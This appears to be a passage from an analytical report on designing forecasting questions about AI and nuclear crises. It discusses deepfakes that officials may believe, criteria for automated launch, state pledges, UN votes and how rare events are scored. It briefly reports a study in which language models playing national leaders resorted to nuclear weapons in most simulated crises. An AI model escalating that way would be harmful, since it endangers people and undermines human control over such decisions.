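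The best evidence that officials can believe a fabricated threat comes from a case that did not involve AI. In December 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defense minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Mohammad Asif, responded on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too." The story attributed the threat to a minister who had left office that May, and Israel's defense ministry called the threat "entirely false" the next day.

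This case is strong because the criticism came from Asif's own side. The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat* quotes a senior foreign ministry official who said that Asif did not appear to have consulted anyone. A former Pakistani ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency complained that he had not verified the story. Asif later deleted the tweet, according to the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). But the same testimony weakens the claim that the state acted, because if he consulted nobody, the message came from one minister and Pakistan's government did nothing.

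On the morning of August 5, 2026, an anonymous account in India posted a fabricated quotation in which Ahmad Vahidi, commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, vowed that Iran would never give up its nuclear weapon ambitions while Israel and the United States had such weapons. *How false nuclear claim about Iran ricocheted from India to Washington*, by Myers, Bergman and Fassihi, traces the quotation through a pro-Israel account and an Israeli television channel into a speech that evening by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. He said Vahidi was "explicitly declaring Iran's intention to keep developing nuclear weapons".

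Netanyahu may have believed the quotation, or he may have found it too useful to check. His spokesman did not address how it got into the speech. Netanyahu had argued for years that Iran wanted a bomb, so he would probably have given a similar speech without the quotation. The only part known to be AI-generated was a cartoonish mushroom cloud next to the words. The picture almost certainly fails the but-for test, because the claim spread as text.

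Some officials claim to believe a fake when they probably don't. In early December 2026, a blog with no earlier posts published a purported transcript of a call between French President Emmanuel Macron and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham about prolonging the war in Ukraine. Sega's *Лондон определи като фалшива "стенограма" между Макрон и Бърнам*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, describes a passage in which Burnham assures Macron that Russia would not use nuclear weapons even if it lost Kaliningrad, its westernmost territory.

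The British and French governments called the transcript a fake. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had "all grounds to believe" it was authentic but gave no evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia summons UK, French envoys over transcript of Macron-Burnham conversation*. Russia summoned both ambassadors, and its foreign ministry promised "concrete, practical measures", according to Yeni Şafak's *Russia summons French, UK ambassadors over alleged Macron-Burnham call*.

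Russian officials' statements can't show that any of them were fooled by the alleged Macron-Burnham transcript, though if such statements were enough, this would be the best-documented case of all. WSOC-TV's *Russia summons UK and French ambassadors over alleged Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, called the episode "a coordinated information campaign" by the Kremlin. Head Topics' *UK and France Summon Russian Ambassadors Over Fake Macron-Burnham Call Transcript* reports that the French ambassador said his meeting touched only marginally on the document. The Kremlin also used the transcript to argue against European participation in peace talks, which Russia had long opposed. Still, nobody outside the Kremlin can rule out that some officials there were fooled.

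An administrator should therefore give most weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests, and to what a government does once the fake is exposed. Asif deleted his tweet. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had reposted the Vahidi quotation, and his post disappeared without explanation. Russia instead said that it did not believe the denials.

The fakes that officials are most likely to believe are also the least likely to change what they do, because those fakes fit what officials already think. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov, for example, said he had no doubts about the transcript because he knew the attitudes of Macron and Burnham so well.

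### Deepfakes that fooled no known official

In 2022, hackers put a message urging Ukrainians to surrender on a television news ticker, and a deepfake of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky saying similar things circulated the same day. Zelensky responded with a short video of his own, calling the messages a childish provocation. Fortune (2022) quotes a researcher who says the deepfake failed because it wasn't convincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. His denial still didn't persuade everyone. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) found commenters in Russia who guessed that Zelensky had posted the deepfake video himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

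OECD's *Deepfake Video of Zelensky Surrender Sparks Misinformation During Ukraine War* (2022) lists the episode as an AI incident because it harmed Ukrainian communities. That would settle whether AI was involved, but the entry doesn't address whether the video deceived any official. Its summary is AI-generated, so a question that relied on this source would depend on one AI system's assessment of another's role in a crisis.

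The Chaudhry video was more successful because it fooled journalists. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025) found that several Indian media companies, including the large broadcaster NDTV, ran its claim as news. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, describes outlets that published reports and then deleted them. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and were fighting at the time, yet no public evidence shows that any Indian official believed the video or ordered anything because of it. Indian fact-checkers debunked another deepfake, in which Trump appeared to say he would "destroy Pakistan", before it had much effect.

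| Case | Fabricated | Made by AI | Seen by an official | Believed | State acted differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asif's nuclear tweet, 2016 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably | Doubtful, as a minister acted alone |
| Zelensky video, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only to deny it |
| Putin broadcast, 2023 | Yes | Probably | Yes | No | Only to deny it and retake the stations |
| Chaudhry video, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No evidence | No evidence |
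| Vahidi quotation, August 2026 | Yes | Only the illustration | Yes | Unclear | Probably not |
| Macron-Burnham transcript, December 2026 | Almost certainly | No evidence | Yes | Claimed, but doubtful | Yes, though perhaps not because of the transcript |

Deepfakes of officials are now so common that a question on only whether one will appear isn't worth writing, because it could resolve YES almost every month. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine* reports that the *New York Times* counted more than 110 deepfakes promoting pro-Iranian narratives in the first two weeks of the Iran war. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organization, found a coordinated deepfake campaign against India that continued for months after the 2025 fighting. In November 2026, India's foreign ministry and the Russian embassy both rejected an altered video that showed the Russian foreign minister mocking his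 Indian counterpart, according to ABP Live's *Fake Video Shows Lavrov Mocking Jaishankar*. A month later, ETV Bharat's *MEA Debunks Fake Video Featuring EU Ambassador, Warns Against AI-Generated Content* (2026) described similar denials of a video of the European Union's ambassador.

Sometimes a government spreads the fake itself. WTOP News' *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation* (2026) traces an AI video of a burning skyscraper in Bahrain to accounts associated with the Iranian government. Polina Sinovets, in an article cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), argues that Putin's use of deepfakes and other disinformation about a "dirty bomb" risked a war between Russia and NATO in October 2022. A question about deception should count such a campaign only if it deceives officials in another state.

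### Deciding what counts as a crisis

"Crisis" is as vague as "incident", so the criteria should name something that outsiders can observe. A change in the alert level of nuclear forces is the marker closest to the danger, but it misses changes that governments keep secret and cases where a leader nearly gives the order but checks first. During a war it is even weaker evidence, because forces may already be on alert and a further change could have many causes.

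An ambassador's recall is public and dated, so it is easy to resolve. But a state can only recall an ambassador it has sent. Pakistan does not recognize Israel, so the 2016 episode could not have met this marker, and neither could a crisis between the United States and Iran. Recalls are also too slow for a crisis that lasts half an hour. The criteria should distinguish a recall, in which a state brings its own ambassador home, from a summons, a much milder step in which it calls in another state's ambassador to complain, as Russia did with the British and French ambassadors over the transcript.

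An official nuclear threat is meant to be public, but it is hard to define. Asif's tweet reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons without saying what Pakistan would do with them. The Metaculus question on aggression over AI advances excludes hints, so the tweet would probably not count. A broader rule would count it, but would also count a lot of routine boasting. This marker also misses threats that governments deliver privately.

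A threat can also be fake. If a question counts nuclear threats that two news organizations report, an invented quotation could resolve it before anyone checks. Fox News broadcast the Vahidi quotation, which was not quite a threat, as genuine and called it "unverified and inaccurate" on air only after the *New York Times* asked about it. The administrator should wait several weeks before accepting any threat as real.

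### A strict and a loose criterion

A strict criterion might require an official inquiry to confirm that an official believed a deepfake and that the state acted because of it. A loose criterion might require only that two major news outlets report that a deepfake contributed to a crisis involving a nuclear-armed state.

| Case | Strict criterion | Loose criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Asif's nuclear tweet, 2016 | No | No, but yes if any fake counts |
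| Zelensky video, 2022 | No | Possibly, since Russia has nuclear weapons |
| Putin broadcast, 2023 | No | Possibly |
| Chaudhry video, 2025 | No | Probably yes |
| Iran war videos, 2026 | No | Probably yes |
| Vahidi quotation, August 2026 | No | Possibly, because of the AI illustration |
| Macron-Burnham transcript, December 2026 | No | No, but yes if any fake counts |

No case meets the strict criterion, even if the AI requirement is dropped. There appears to have been no inquiry into Asif's tweet, and the *New York Times*, as relayed by NDTV, wrote only that he "apparently believed" the story. Five cases could meet the loose criterion, but in none of them did a deepfake demonstrably deceive an official. The loose criterion also misses the case in which a fake most clearly deceived a minister.

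The loose criterion also depends on the outlets that the fakes deceive. NDTV, which most definitions would count as a major outlet, carried the Chaudhry claim. Two outlets may also be repeating one account, as with the Chinese ship. ABC News' *Russia summons UK, French ambassadors over Macron-Burnham transcript branded fake* (2026) is the same wire story that WSOC-TV, a local American station, carried.

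Some invented numbers show how far apart the forecasts would be. Say that in a given year there is a 0.5 percent chance that a deepfake really does cause a nuclear crisis. An official inquiry would confirm one such crisis in ten, while two outlets would report nine in ten. If no real case occurs, there is still a 5 percent chance that two outlets wrongly report one. The correct forecasts are then:

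strict: 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.05 percent

loose: 0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05 ≈ 5.4 percent

The strict criterion gives a forecast one-tenth of the true risk, while the loose criterion gives 5.4 percent, about eleven times the true risk. Only about 8 percent of YES resolutions under the loose criterion would be correct. Most of the 5.4 percent is the chance of a press error, so better reporting standards would help more than better forecasters.

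### A specimen question

**Will a nuclear-armed state take a crisis step because its officials believed a deepfake, between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031?**

- **Media.** A video, recording or image that was in circulation before the step and whose central claim was false. AI must have made the part that carried the claim. Text does not count, whoever or whatever wrote it.
- **Crisis step.** The state raises the readiness of its nuclear forces, recalls an ambassador, or warns another state by referring to its own nuclear weapons. The warning must be public and come from the head of state or government, the defense or foreign minister, or the top military commander.
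- **Belief.** An official inquiry or officials of that state say that whoever took the step was deceived, or the state reverses the step within 30 days of the fake's exposure. Insisting that the media is genuine is not evidence of belief.
- **Cause.** The step would not have happened if the deepfake had not existed.
- **Evidence.** Each point needs support from an official inquiry, an admission by the state's government, or original reporting by two independent news organizations that neither has retracted after 30 days. Published analyses by two independent forensic or fact-checking groups can also establish that AI made the media.
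- **Reporting deadline.** January 1, 2034. If no qualifying case is public by then, the question resolves NO. If everything except AI's part is established, the question is annulled, unless another case qualifies.

The question compares the deepfake with no fake at all. Comparing it with a cruder fake would better measure how much danger AI adds, since a badly edited web page was enough to prompt Asif's nuclear threat, but that question would be nearly impossible to resolve.

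If that page had been a deepfake video, his tweet would probably have resolved the question YES. A defense minister responded to the fabricated story by referring to his country's nuclear weapons in a warning to another state, and he later withdrew the warning. He consulted nobody, but that doesn't matter because a rival reading the tweet couldn't know it. The Macron-Burnham transcript fails because it is text, because a summons is not a recall, and because Russia stood by it. Netanyahu's speech also fails because he threatened nobody with nuclear weapons and AI supplied only the illustration.

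A leader who regretted a reckless nuclear threat could still exploit the rule on reversals by withdrawing the threat and blaming a deepfake. In a war with hundreds of deepfakes in circulation, there would always be one to blame. The two news organizations would then have to find out whether anyone in the leader's office had seen that video before the leader made the threat.

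## Writing criteria for automated launch

Unlike a deepfake, a machine that can launch nuclear weapons can do harm without convincing anyone. People usually call this "automated launch", a phrase that could cover at least five arrangements. Some contain no AI, and most keep a person somewhere in the chain.

### Five arrangements

Perimeter, a Soviet system that Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the closest known approach to automated launch. It went on duty in 1985 and was meant to allow retaliation if an American strike killed the country's leaders before they could order a response. According to former Soviet officers and the researchers who interviewed them, the leadership would switch it on during a crisis. It would then follow fixed rules, checking for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and for a loss of contact with the General Staff. If it found both, a few officers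 in a deep bunker could fire command rockets, which would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. The same accounts say that Soviet planners considered and rejected a version without the officers. Russian commanders have since said that Perimeter is still in service, but Moscow has not published how the current version works.

A leader can also give officers permission in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let some American commanders use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. Documents proving this became public only in 1998.

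The other three arrangements involve newer software. In the first, a machine could recommend a launch and leave a person a few minutes to approve it. In the second, machine learning could help earlier, by sorting intelligence or drafting options. In *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Trevithick (2025) quotes General Anthony Cotton, who headed US Strategic Command, as wanting to offer a president options within a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. In the third, a system could detect an attack, decide to respond and launch on its own.

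The columns below are phrases that a question writer might choose. As in the earlier specimen questions, AI means software that learned from data.

| Arrangement | "No human approves the launch" | "An AI system has launch authority" | "The country's leader does not decide" | "AI plays a part in the launch decision" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter, as usually described | No | No | Yes | No |
| Officers with advance permission | No | No | Yes | No |
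| Quick approval of an AI recommendation | No | Not formally | No | Yes |
| Machine learning in decision support | No | No | No | Yes |
| System that launches unaided | Yes | Only if it learned from data | Yes | Only if it learned from data |

The last phrase is the loosest, and an intelligence summary would probably be enough to resolve it YES. The third phrase covers two arrangements that need no AI. Only the first is limited to the case most people fear, and a question writer still has to define "approval" when using it.

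### Why "a human in the loop" settles little

Military officers distinguish a human *in* the loop, who must act before the machine can proceed, from a human *on* the loop, who watches and can intervene. With a human on the loop, a missile launches if the person does nothing. Trevithick reports that officials at a US Air Force and Space Force panel in March 2025 promised a human in the loop, or at least on it.

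The generals who insisted on a human role described it differently. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that the president would always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Major General Ty Neuman wanted a human in the loop, but said that person was there to "make sure that the data that's being transmitted is exactly right". He also wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the crew. The president would still decide, but software would affect whether the order arrived.

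Perimeter also has humans in its loop, although none of them is the country's leader. A usable criterion therefore has to specify the person, the action they must take, and whether the missile launches if they do nothing. The last part is the most useful because it has a definite answer, but it does not show how much thought went into an approval.

### What a launch would reveal

If a state launched a missile, satellites and radars would show where the missile came from and where it was going, and seismic stations would detect an underground or surface explosion. None of these instruments could show whether a machine or an officer gave the order. Only the launching state would have records of that, and it would have reasons to misdescribe them. For example, blaming a malfunction might avert retaliation.

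Official accounts can change even when both governments want calm. In March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile landed in Pakistan. Two days later India's defense ministry blamed a technical malfunction, but in August the air force dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. A question on whether a technical malfunction would send a missile across that border could have resolved YES in March and NO in August, each time based on an official source.

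A question about the launch itself would almost never resolve YES, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some state has given a machine launch authority, a 1 percent chance that such a machine would then launch within five years, and a one in four chance that outsiders could establish this by the deadline. The right forecast is:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000

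If the question resolves NO, the probability that some state has handed launch authority to an automated system falls only from 10 percent to 9.98 percent. People want to know about that arrangement, and a NO resolution gives them almost no evidence about it.

### What states have promised

Promises are much easier to check. The main ones cover different things:

| Commitment | What stays under human control | Standing |
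|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | One administration's policy, which Strategic Command repeated in 2025 |
| British, French and US paper to the United Nations, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | Does not mention AI |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not binding |
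| Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 | Nuclear decisions | A statement of policy in law |
| India at the UN, October 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | A speech to a committee |

The word "informing" makes the first two commitments much broader than the others. A state that let software assess its warning data without human review would break those two, but it could still keep the Biden-Xi commitment if a person gave the final order. Shanahan, a retired US general who worked on military AI, calls the Biden-Xi consensus encouraging but thinks it draws attention away from how AI affects what leaders believe.

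Congress passed Section 1638, but the section only states a policy and creates no penalty for breaking it. A stronger bill from 2023, whose sponsors included Senator Edward Markey, would have barred federal spending on systems that launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The answer to a question about whether US law "prohibits" automated launch could therefore depend on whether an administrator reads a statement of policy as a prohibition.

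According to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026), India's delegate told the UN disarmament committee that India supports the principle that the decision "should be taken by humans". Under the wording of the Metaculus question on the Posture Review, humans must decide, so an administrator applying it to India's statement would also have to judge whether "should" is strong enough.

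The absence of a promise can also be misleading. Shanahan notes that a US-led declaration on military AI originally included language on human control of nuclear weapons, but that the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A question asking whether the final declaration would contain that language would have resolved NO without any change in how the United States controlled its weapons.

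The opposite error is more serious. A question in 1960 on whether the US government would affirm that only the president could order the use of nuclear weapons might well have resolved YES while Eisenhower's secret instructions were in force. A state that has secretly delegated launch authority has almost as much reason to deny it as a state that hasn't. Suppose that 80 percent of states that keep humans in control would publicly promise to do so, and that 60 percent of states that secretly don't would make the same promise. If the prior chance of secret delegation was 10 percent, a promise lowers it only to 7.7 percent.

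### Votes at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The resolution demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies saying their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The vote was 118 in favor and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, according to the official record. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the text in November by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, so a question about how many states would vote against it needs to specify which vote.

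Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state abstained on or opposed the resolution. These votes are poor evidence that those states want machines to launch their weapons. The resolution cites the Biden-Xi statement and the British and French commitments with approval, and the United States voted against it while its military was publicly making the same commitment.

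A state's vote on a resolution reflects more than its view of the provision that interests a forecaster. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had voted for a similar one in 2024. It objected that the text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology. That objection probably explains part of its vote on the nuclear resolution too, so a question on how Washington would vote in 2025 was mostly about its attitude to international regulation.

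The subject returned to the Assembly's agenda in the session that opened in September 2026. In October, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*, the United States said the UN was the wrong place to debate military "superintelligence". A search found no report of a vote on a new nuclear text in that session, though there may have been one.

Other UN meetings offer dated events with clear outcomes, but those outcomes are even weaker evidence about nuclear-armed states. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* describes a declaration of December 4, 2026, by the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The declaration called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, but all nine had boycotted the conference. The older Non-Proliferation Treaty includes five of the nine, but its review conference ended in May 2026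 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). A question on whether that conference would agree on language about AI would have resolved NO, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI.

### What procurement shows

Contracts and budgets are closer to practice than speeches are. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by China's military. None was for a project that used AI in nuclear decisions. This is evidence of what the Chinese military openly seeks to buy, but a state that wanted to automate its launches would be unlikely to publish a request for proposals.

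SIPRI (2026), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examines AI in the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States. It relies partly on technical, media and industry reports because the official positions are unclear.

Experts disagree about whether AI is already in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that participants at a February 2026 roundtable took it as given that AI was already in some components. Both could be right, because Mishra and Reiner count decades-old automation as AI, and a tool that predicts when a radio will need repairs is a component of NC3 but is far removed from launch decisions. The roundtable sorted possible uses into eight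 groups, from weapons research to "force direction", which includes both more resilient communications and fully automated launch authority. A procurement question should therefore name specific uses, as the Institute for Security and Technology's 2022 questions did.

### Would any state hand over the decision?

AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Leaders trust their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives, and an elected leader who suggested it would face public outrage. Autocrats are even less inclined to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can authorize a launch. An enemy could also try to manipulate the system's inputs, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Militaries also have little use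 for such a system, since AI helps them most with finding moving targets, and most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance.

On this view, experiments in which language models play national leaders are irrelevant unless a government would give a model that role. AI Frontiers mentions one such experiment, a King's College London study in which models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises.

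The argument is persuasive for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact with his forces, but Perimeter and Eisenhower's instructions were for leaders who might not be. A government that fears losing its command in the first minutes of a war has a reason to prepare a response that doesn't depend on any leader, and faster or stealthier missiles would strengthen that reason. Still, the history partly supports AI Frontiers, because both states relied on human officers. By the available accounts, the Soviet Union rejected full automation even when it feared a surprise attack.

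Shanahan worries about a different risk, one that could arise even if no one hands control to AI. He expects AI to spread through the intelligence, surveillance and planning systems around NC3, where errors could pass from one system to another. People tend to trust machines too much, especially under time pressure, and leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are reading. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

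The AI Frontiers article argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment. But if AI has written the summary, ranked the threats and drafted the options, it has already helped to form that judgment, and the leader may see nothing to disagree with. The article also gives some reasons for concern. It says that maneuvering hypersonic weapons could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to under 10, and that leaders under pressure tend to lock on to the first ideas they hear. A panelist at the Federation's roundtable made a related point, saying he or she thought slow human diplomacy helps to calm a crisis.

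The two positions are compatible. Formal delegation to a machine is improbable, but heavy reliance on AI advice seems likely as militaries adopt more of it. Shanahan doesn't measure how often officers would defer to a faulty recommendation, so the size of the danger is unknown. The Chinese ship incident is evidence for both sides, since commanders acted on a chatbot's finding but people caught the mistake. They had time to recheck the report, and a president facing incoming missiles might not.

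### A specimen question

**Will a nuclear-armed state have software in service that can launch nuclear weapons without a person's approval, at any time between January 1, 2027 and December 31, 2031?**

- **Arrangement.** Once the software concludes that a launch is warranted, the weapons launch unless somebody intervenes. If nothing launches until a person acts, the arrangement does not count, however little time that person has. Switching the system on beforehand is not approval.
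- **Software.** Any kind counts, including fixed rules. A companion question with the same text counts only software whose behavior comes mainly from training on data.
- **In service.** The state's forces can use the software with real nuclear weapons. Research, simulations and exercises do not count.
- **Evidence.** An official statement or document from that state, an official inquiry, or original reporting by two independent news organizations. The evidence must say that a launch needs no human action. A rival government's accusation is not enough.
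- **Reporting deadline.** January 1, 2042. If no qualifying system is public by then, the question resolves NO. If a system is public but credible accounts still disagree about whether a person must act, the question is annulled, unless another system qualifies.

The main question counts every kind of software because outsiders might learn that a system can launch by itself long before they learn how it was built. The ten-year wait after the last possible date is much longer than in the specimen questions on false alarms and deepfakes, because a launch arrangement is easier to keep secret than bombers taking off. Perimeter entered service in 1985, and the American researcher Bruce Blair described it in the *New York Times* in 1993, so a two-year wait after a period that ended in 1989 would have ended before his account appeared.

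With a deadline in 2000, the question would have covered Perimeter but should still have resolved NO, because officers had to act. An administrator who relied on the headline of Blair's article, "Russia's Doomsday Machine", could easily have resolved it YES. Like Perimeter, Eisenhower's instructions would not have counted, because they gave authority to people.

The evidence rule also covers boasts. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, publicly reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand". He was a senior official talking about a real system, but he didn't say whether anyone still has to approve a launch.

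If any human approval rules out a YES, a government could avoid one by giving a single officer a button and thirty seconds to press it. Question writers could try to close this loophole by requiring "meaningful" approval, but the administrator would then need to know what the officer could see, how long they had and whether they had ever refused in an exercise. States are unlikely to publish these details, so a rule that accepts any human approval can at least be resolved.

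## Why the forecasts are few and hard to interpret

Secrecy affects forecasts as well as answers. The worked forecasts for false alarms, deepfakes and automated launch all follow one formula, which also allows for false reports:

P(YES) = P(event) × P(public in time | event) + P(no event) × P(false report | no event)

Forecasters seldom publish these parts separately, so readers usually see only the total.

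### How secrecy can reverse a comparison

Wehsener and colleagues report that one Pro Forecaster in the 2022 project on neural networks in NC3 did give two of the parts. These are the first two rows of the table, and the other two follow from them if we ignore false reports.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of integration by 2028 | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that the public learns of it by 2038 | 35% | 15% |
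| Forecast (the two multiplied) | 21% | 10.5% |
| Chance that integration happened anyway, if the question resolves NO | 49% | 66% |

The country more likely to integrate a network gets a forecast half as high as the other country's. The team's medians of 20 and 15 percent are also lower for the likelier country, so a reader who took them as a ranking of which military was adopting AI faster would get the forecasters' view backwards. Even if both questions resolved NO in 2038, this forecaster should still believe that China had probably integrated a network.

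A forecast of about 10 percent could also come from someone who gave China one chance in ten of integrating a network and was sure that the public would hear about it. The median doesn't show how many forecasters held each view, but it does show that they disagreed about secrecy. At least half the team must have given China 15 percent or more. If those forecasters had all put the chance of disclosure at 15 percent, they would have had to be certain that China would integrate a network.

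The chance of disclosure also depends on the kind of event. The forecasters expected large integrations to become public more often than changes to a subcomponent, so a YES resolution would probably involve a conspicuous system. A small network inside a radar's signal processor could cause trouble just as easily but is less likely to make the news.

Forecasts can change when nothing about the weapons has changed. If Congress ordered the Pentagon to publish a list of neural networks in NC3, and this raised the chance of disclosure from 35 to 90 percent, the same forecaster's figure for the United States would rise from 21 to 54 percent.

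False reports hardly matter in this example. A 2 percent chance of a wrong but credible story would add 0.8 percentage points to the American forecast. For an event with a one in a thousand chance, the same chance of a false story would account for nearly all of the forecast. The loose criterion for deepfakes had this problem.

### Why scores reveal little about rare events

Even without secrecy, it would be hard to find out who forecasts these events well. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Bosse and colleagues used the Brier score to compare AI models on about 1,500 ordinary questions and reported averages from 0.134 for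 the best of three models to 0.179 for the worst.

If an event has a true probability p, a forecast of f costs on average (f − p)² more than a forecast of p would. Take an event with a 0.1 percent chance and a forecaster who says 1 percent, which is ten times too high:

(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error. A forecaster who says 1 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent therefore loses only 0.000081. Someone who says 60 percent when the truth is 70 percent loses 0.01, over a hundred times as much, although that error matters far less to a government deciding how much to spend on preventing an accidental war. If the true probability is 0.1 percent, a forecaster who always says zero loses even less, 0.000001 a question.

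These tiny differences stay small even when summed over many questions. If a hundred independent questions each ask about an event with a 0.1 percent chance, most likely none of the events happens, and a forecaster who said 0.1 percent every time finishes 0.0099 ahead of one who said 1 percent. Saying 70 percent instead of 60 percent on a single ordinary question that resolves YES gains 0.07, about seven times as much.

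A logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave the actual outcome, separates small probabilities better and gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event happens. But no score can make up for the lack of events. If the true chance were 1 percent on each of the hundred questions, there would be a 37 percent chance that nothing happened, and any sensible score would then rank the forecaster who said 0.1 percent above the one who said 1 percent. Nobody has a hundred independent questions about AI and nuclear incidents, and even ten would be hard to find.

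The longest test of nuclear forecasts so far shows how much the results can depend on one event. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which states would declare themselves nuclear powers and which borders would move. Some forecasts looked 25 years ahead, so the scoring could not be finished until 2022. Specialists had predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as if certain near misses had happened. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired the bomb before 2022, but would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. The lead itself is uncertain because the samples were small and the study had other weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge.

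### What four quiet years rule out

As far as the public record goes, no AI system has caused a nuclear alert in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. That sounds reassuring, but it is very weak evidence. If the chance of such an alert is r in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of four quiet years is (1 − r)⁴. The usual 95 percent confidence bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

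(1 − r)⁴ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53

The record therefore excludes only rates above about 53 percent a year. Nobody believes the rate is near that high, so four quiet years should barely change anyone's estimate. For comparison, the 81 years since 1945 without a nuclear attack in war give a bound of 3.6 percent a year. It would take 299 quiet years to push the bound below 1 percent, and the technology would change before then.

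Secrecy removes even the weak bound. If the public learned of only one such alert in three, a world with an AI-caused alert every year would still have a 20 percent chance of going four years without a report, so the record could not rule out alerts that frequent.

A forecast that resolves NO has the same problem. In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists in nonproliferation and national security for the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The median answer was 20 percent, and no attack occurred. Even if 20 percent was exactly right, there was an 80 percent chance of no attack, so the outcome is weak evidence against their estimate.

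Questions with different deadlines also need a conversion before anyone can compare them. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a risk that stays constant:

P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Here f is the yearly chance and T the number of years. A risk of 1 percent a year comes to 63.4 percent over a century. People wrongly get 100 percent by adding the yearly figures, or 1 percent by averaging them. Someone who averages gives nearly the same forecast for 2030 as for 2050, so a reader can't tell whether that person expects the danger to fade or failed to compound the yearly risk.

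### Why few people write or answer these questions

People who choose forecasting questions tend, with good reason, to leave out improbable events, as the IARPA contest did. Tetlock and colleagues, in their study of slow-moving change, required a variable to have changed in at least 5 percent of cases over long periods, because forecasters can too easily look skilled on rarer events. Bosse and colleagues at first planned to discard any question with a forecast below 2 percent or above 98 percent as trivial, and kept them only because there were so few. A question about an AI-caused nuclear incident would probably fail both tests.

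Writing and resolving these questions also takes work. An expert who checked ordinary questions by hand for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes on each, even with AI assistance. Deciding whether an AI system was a but-for cause of a secret alert could take weeks, and the administrator might have to annul the question anyway.

The long wait for an answer gives forecasters one reason to avoid these questions. In 1997, Tetlock asked some of his participants about nuclear war over the next hundred years. Those forecasts can't be fully resolved until 2097, when the participants will almost certainly be dead.

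On a real-money market, the long wait for a question to resolve distorts the price. Suppose YES on a ten-year question trades at 5 cents and a trader is certain that the answer will be NO. She can buy NO for 95 cents and collect a dollar ten years later, a return of about 0.5 percent a year. Unless the platform pays interest, she would do better with a government bond. Traders therefore have little reason to push the price down from 5 cents to 1 cent, and a 5 percent forecast may reflect only that lack of incentive.

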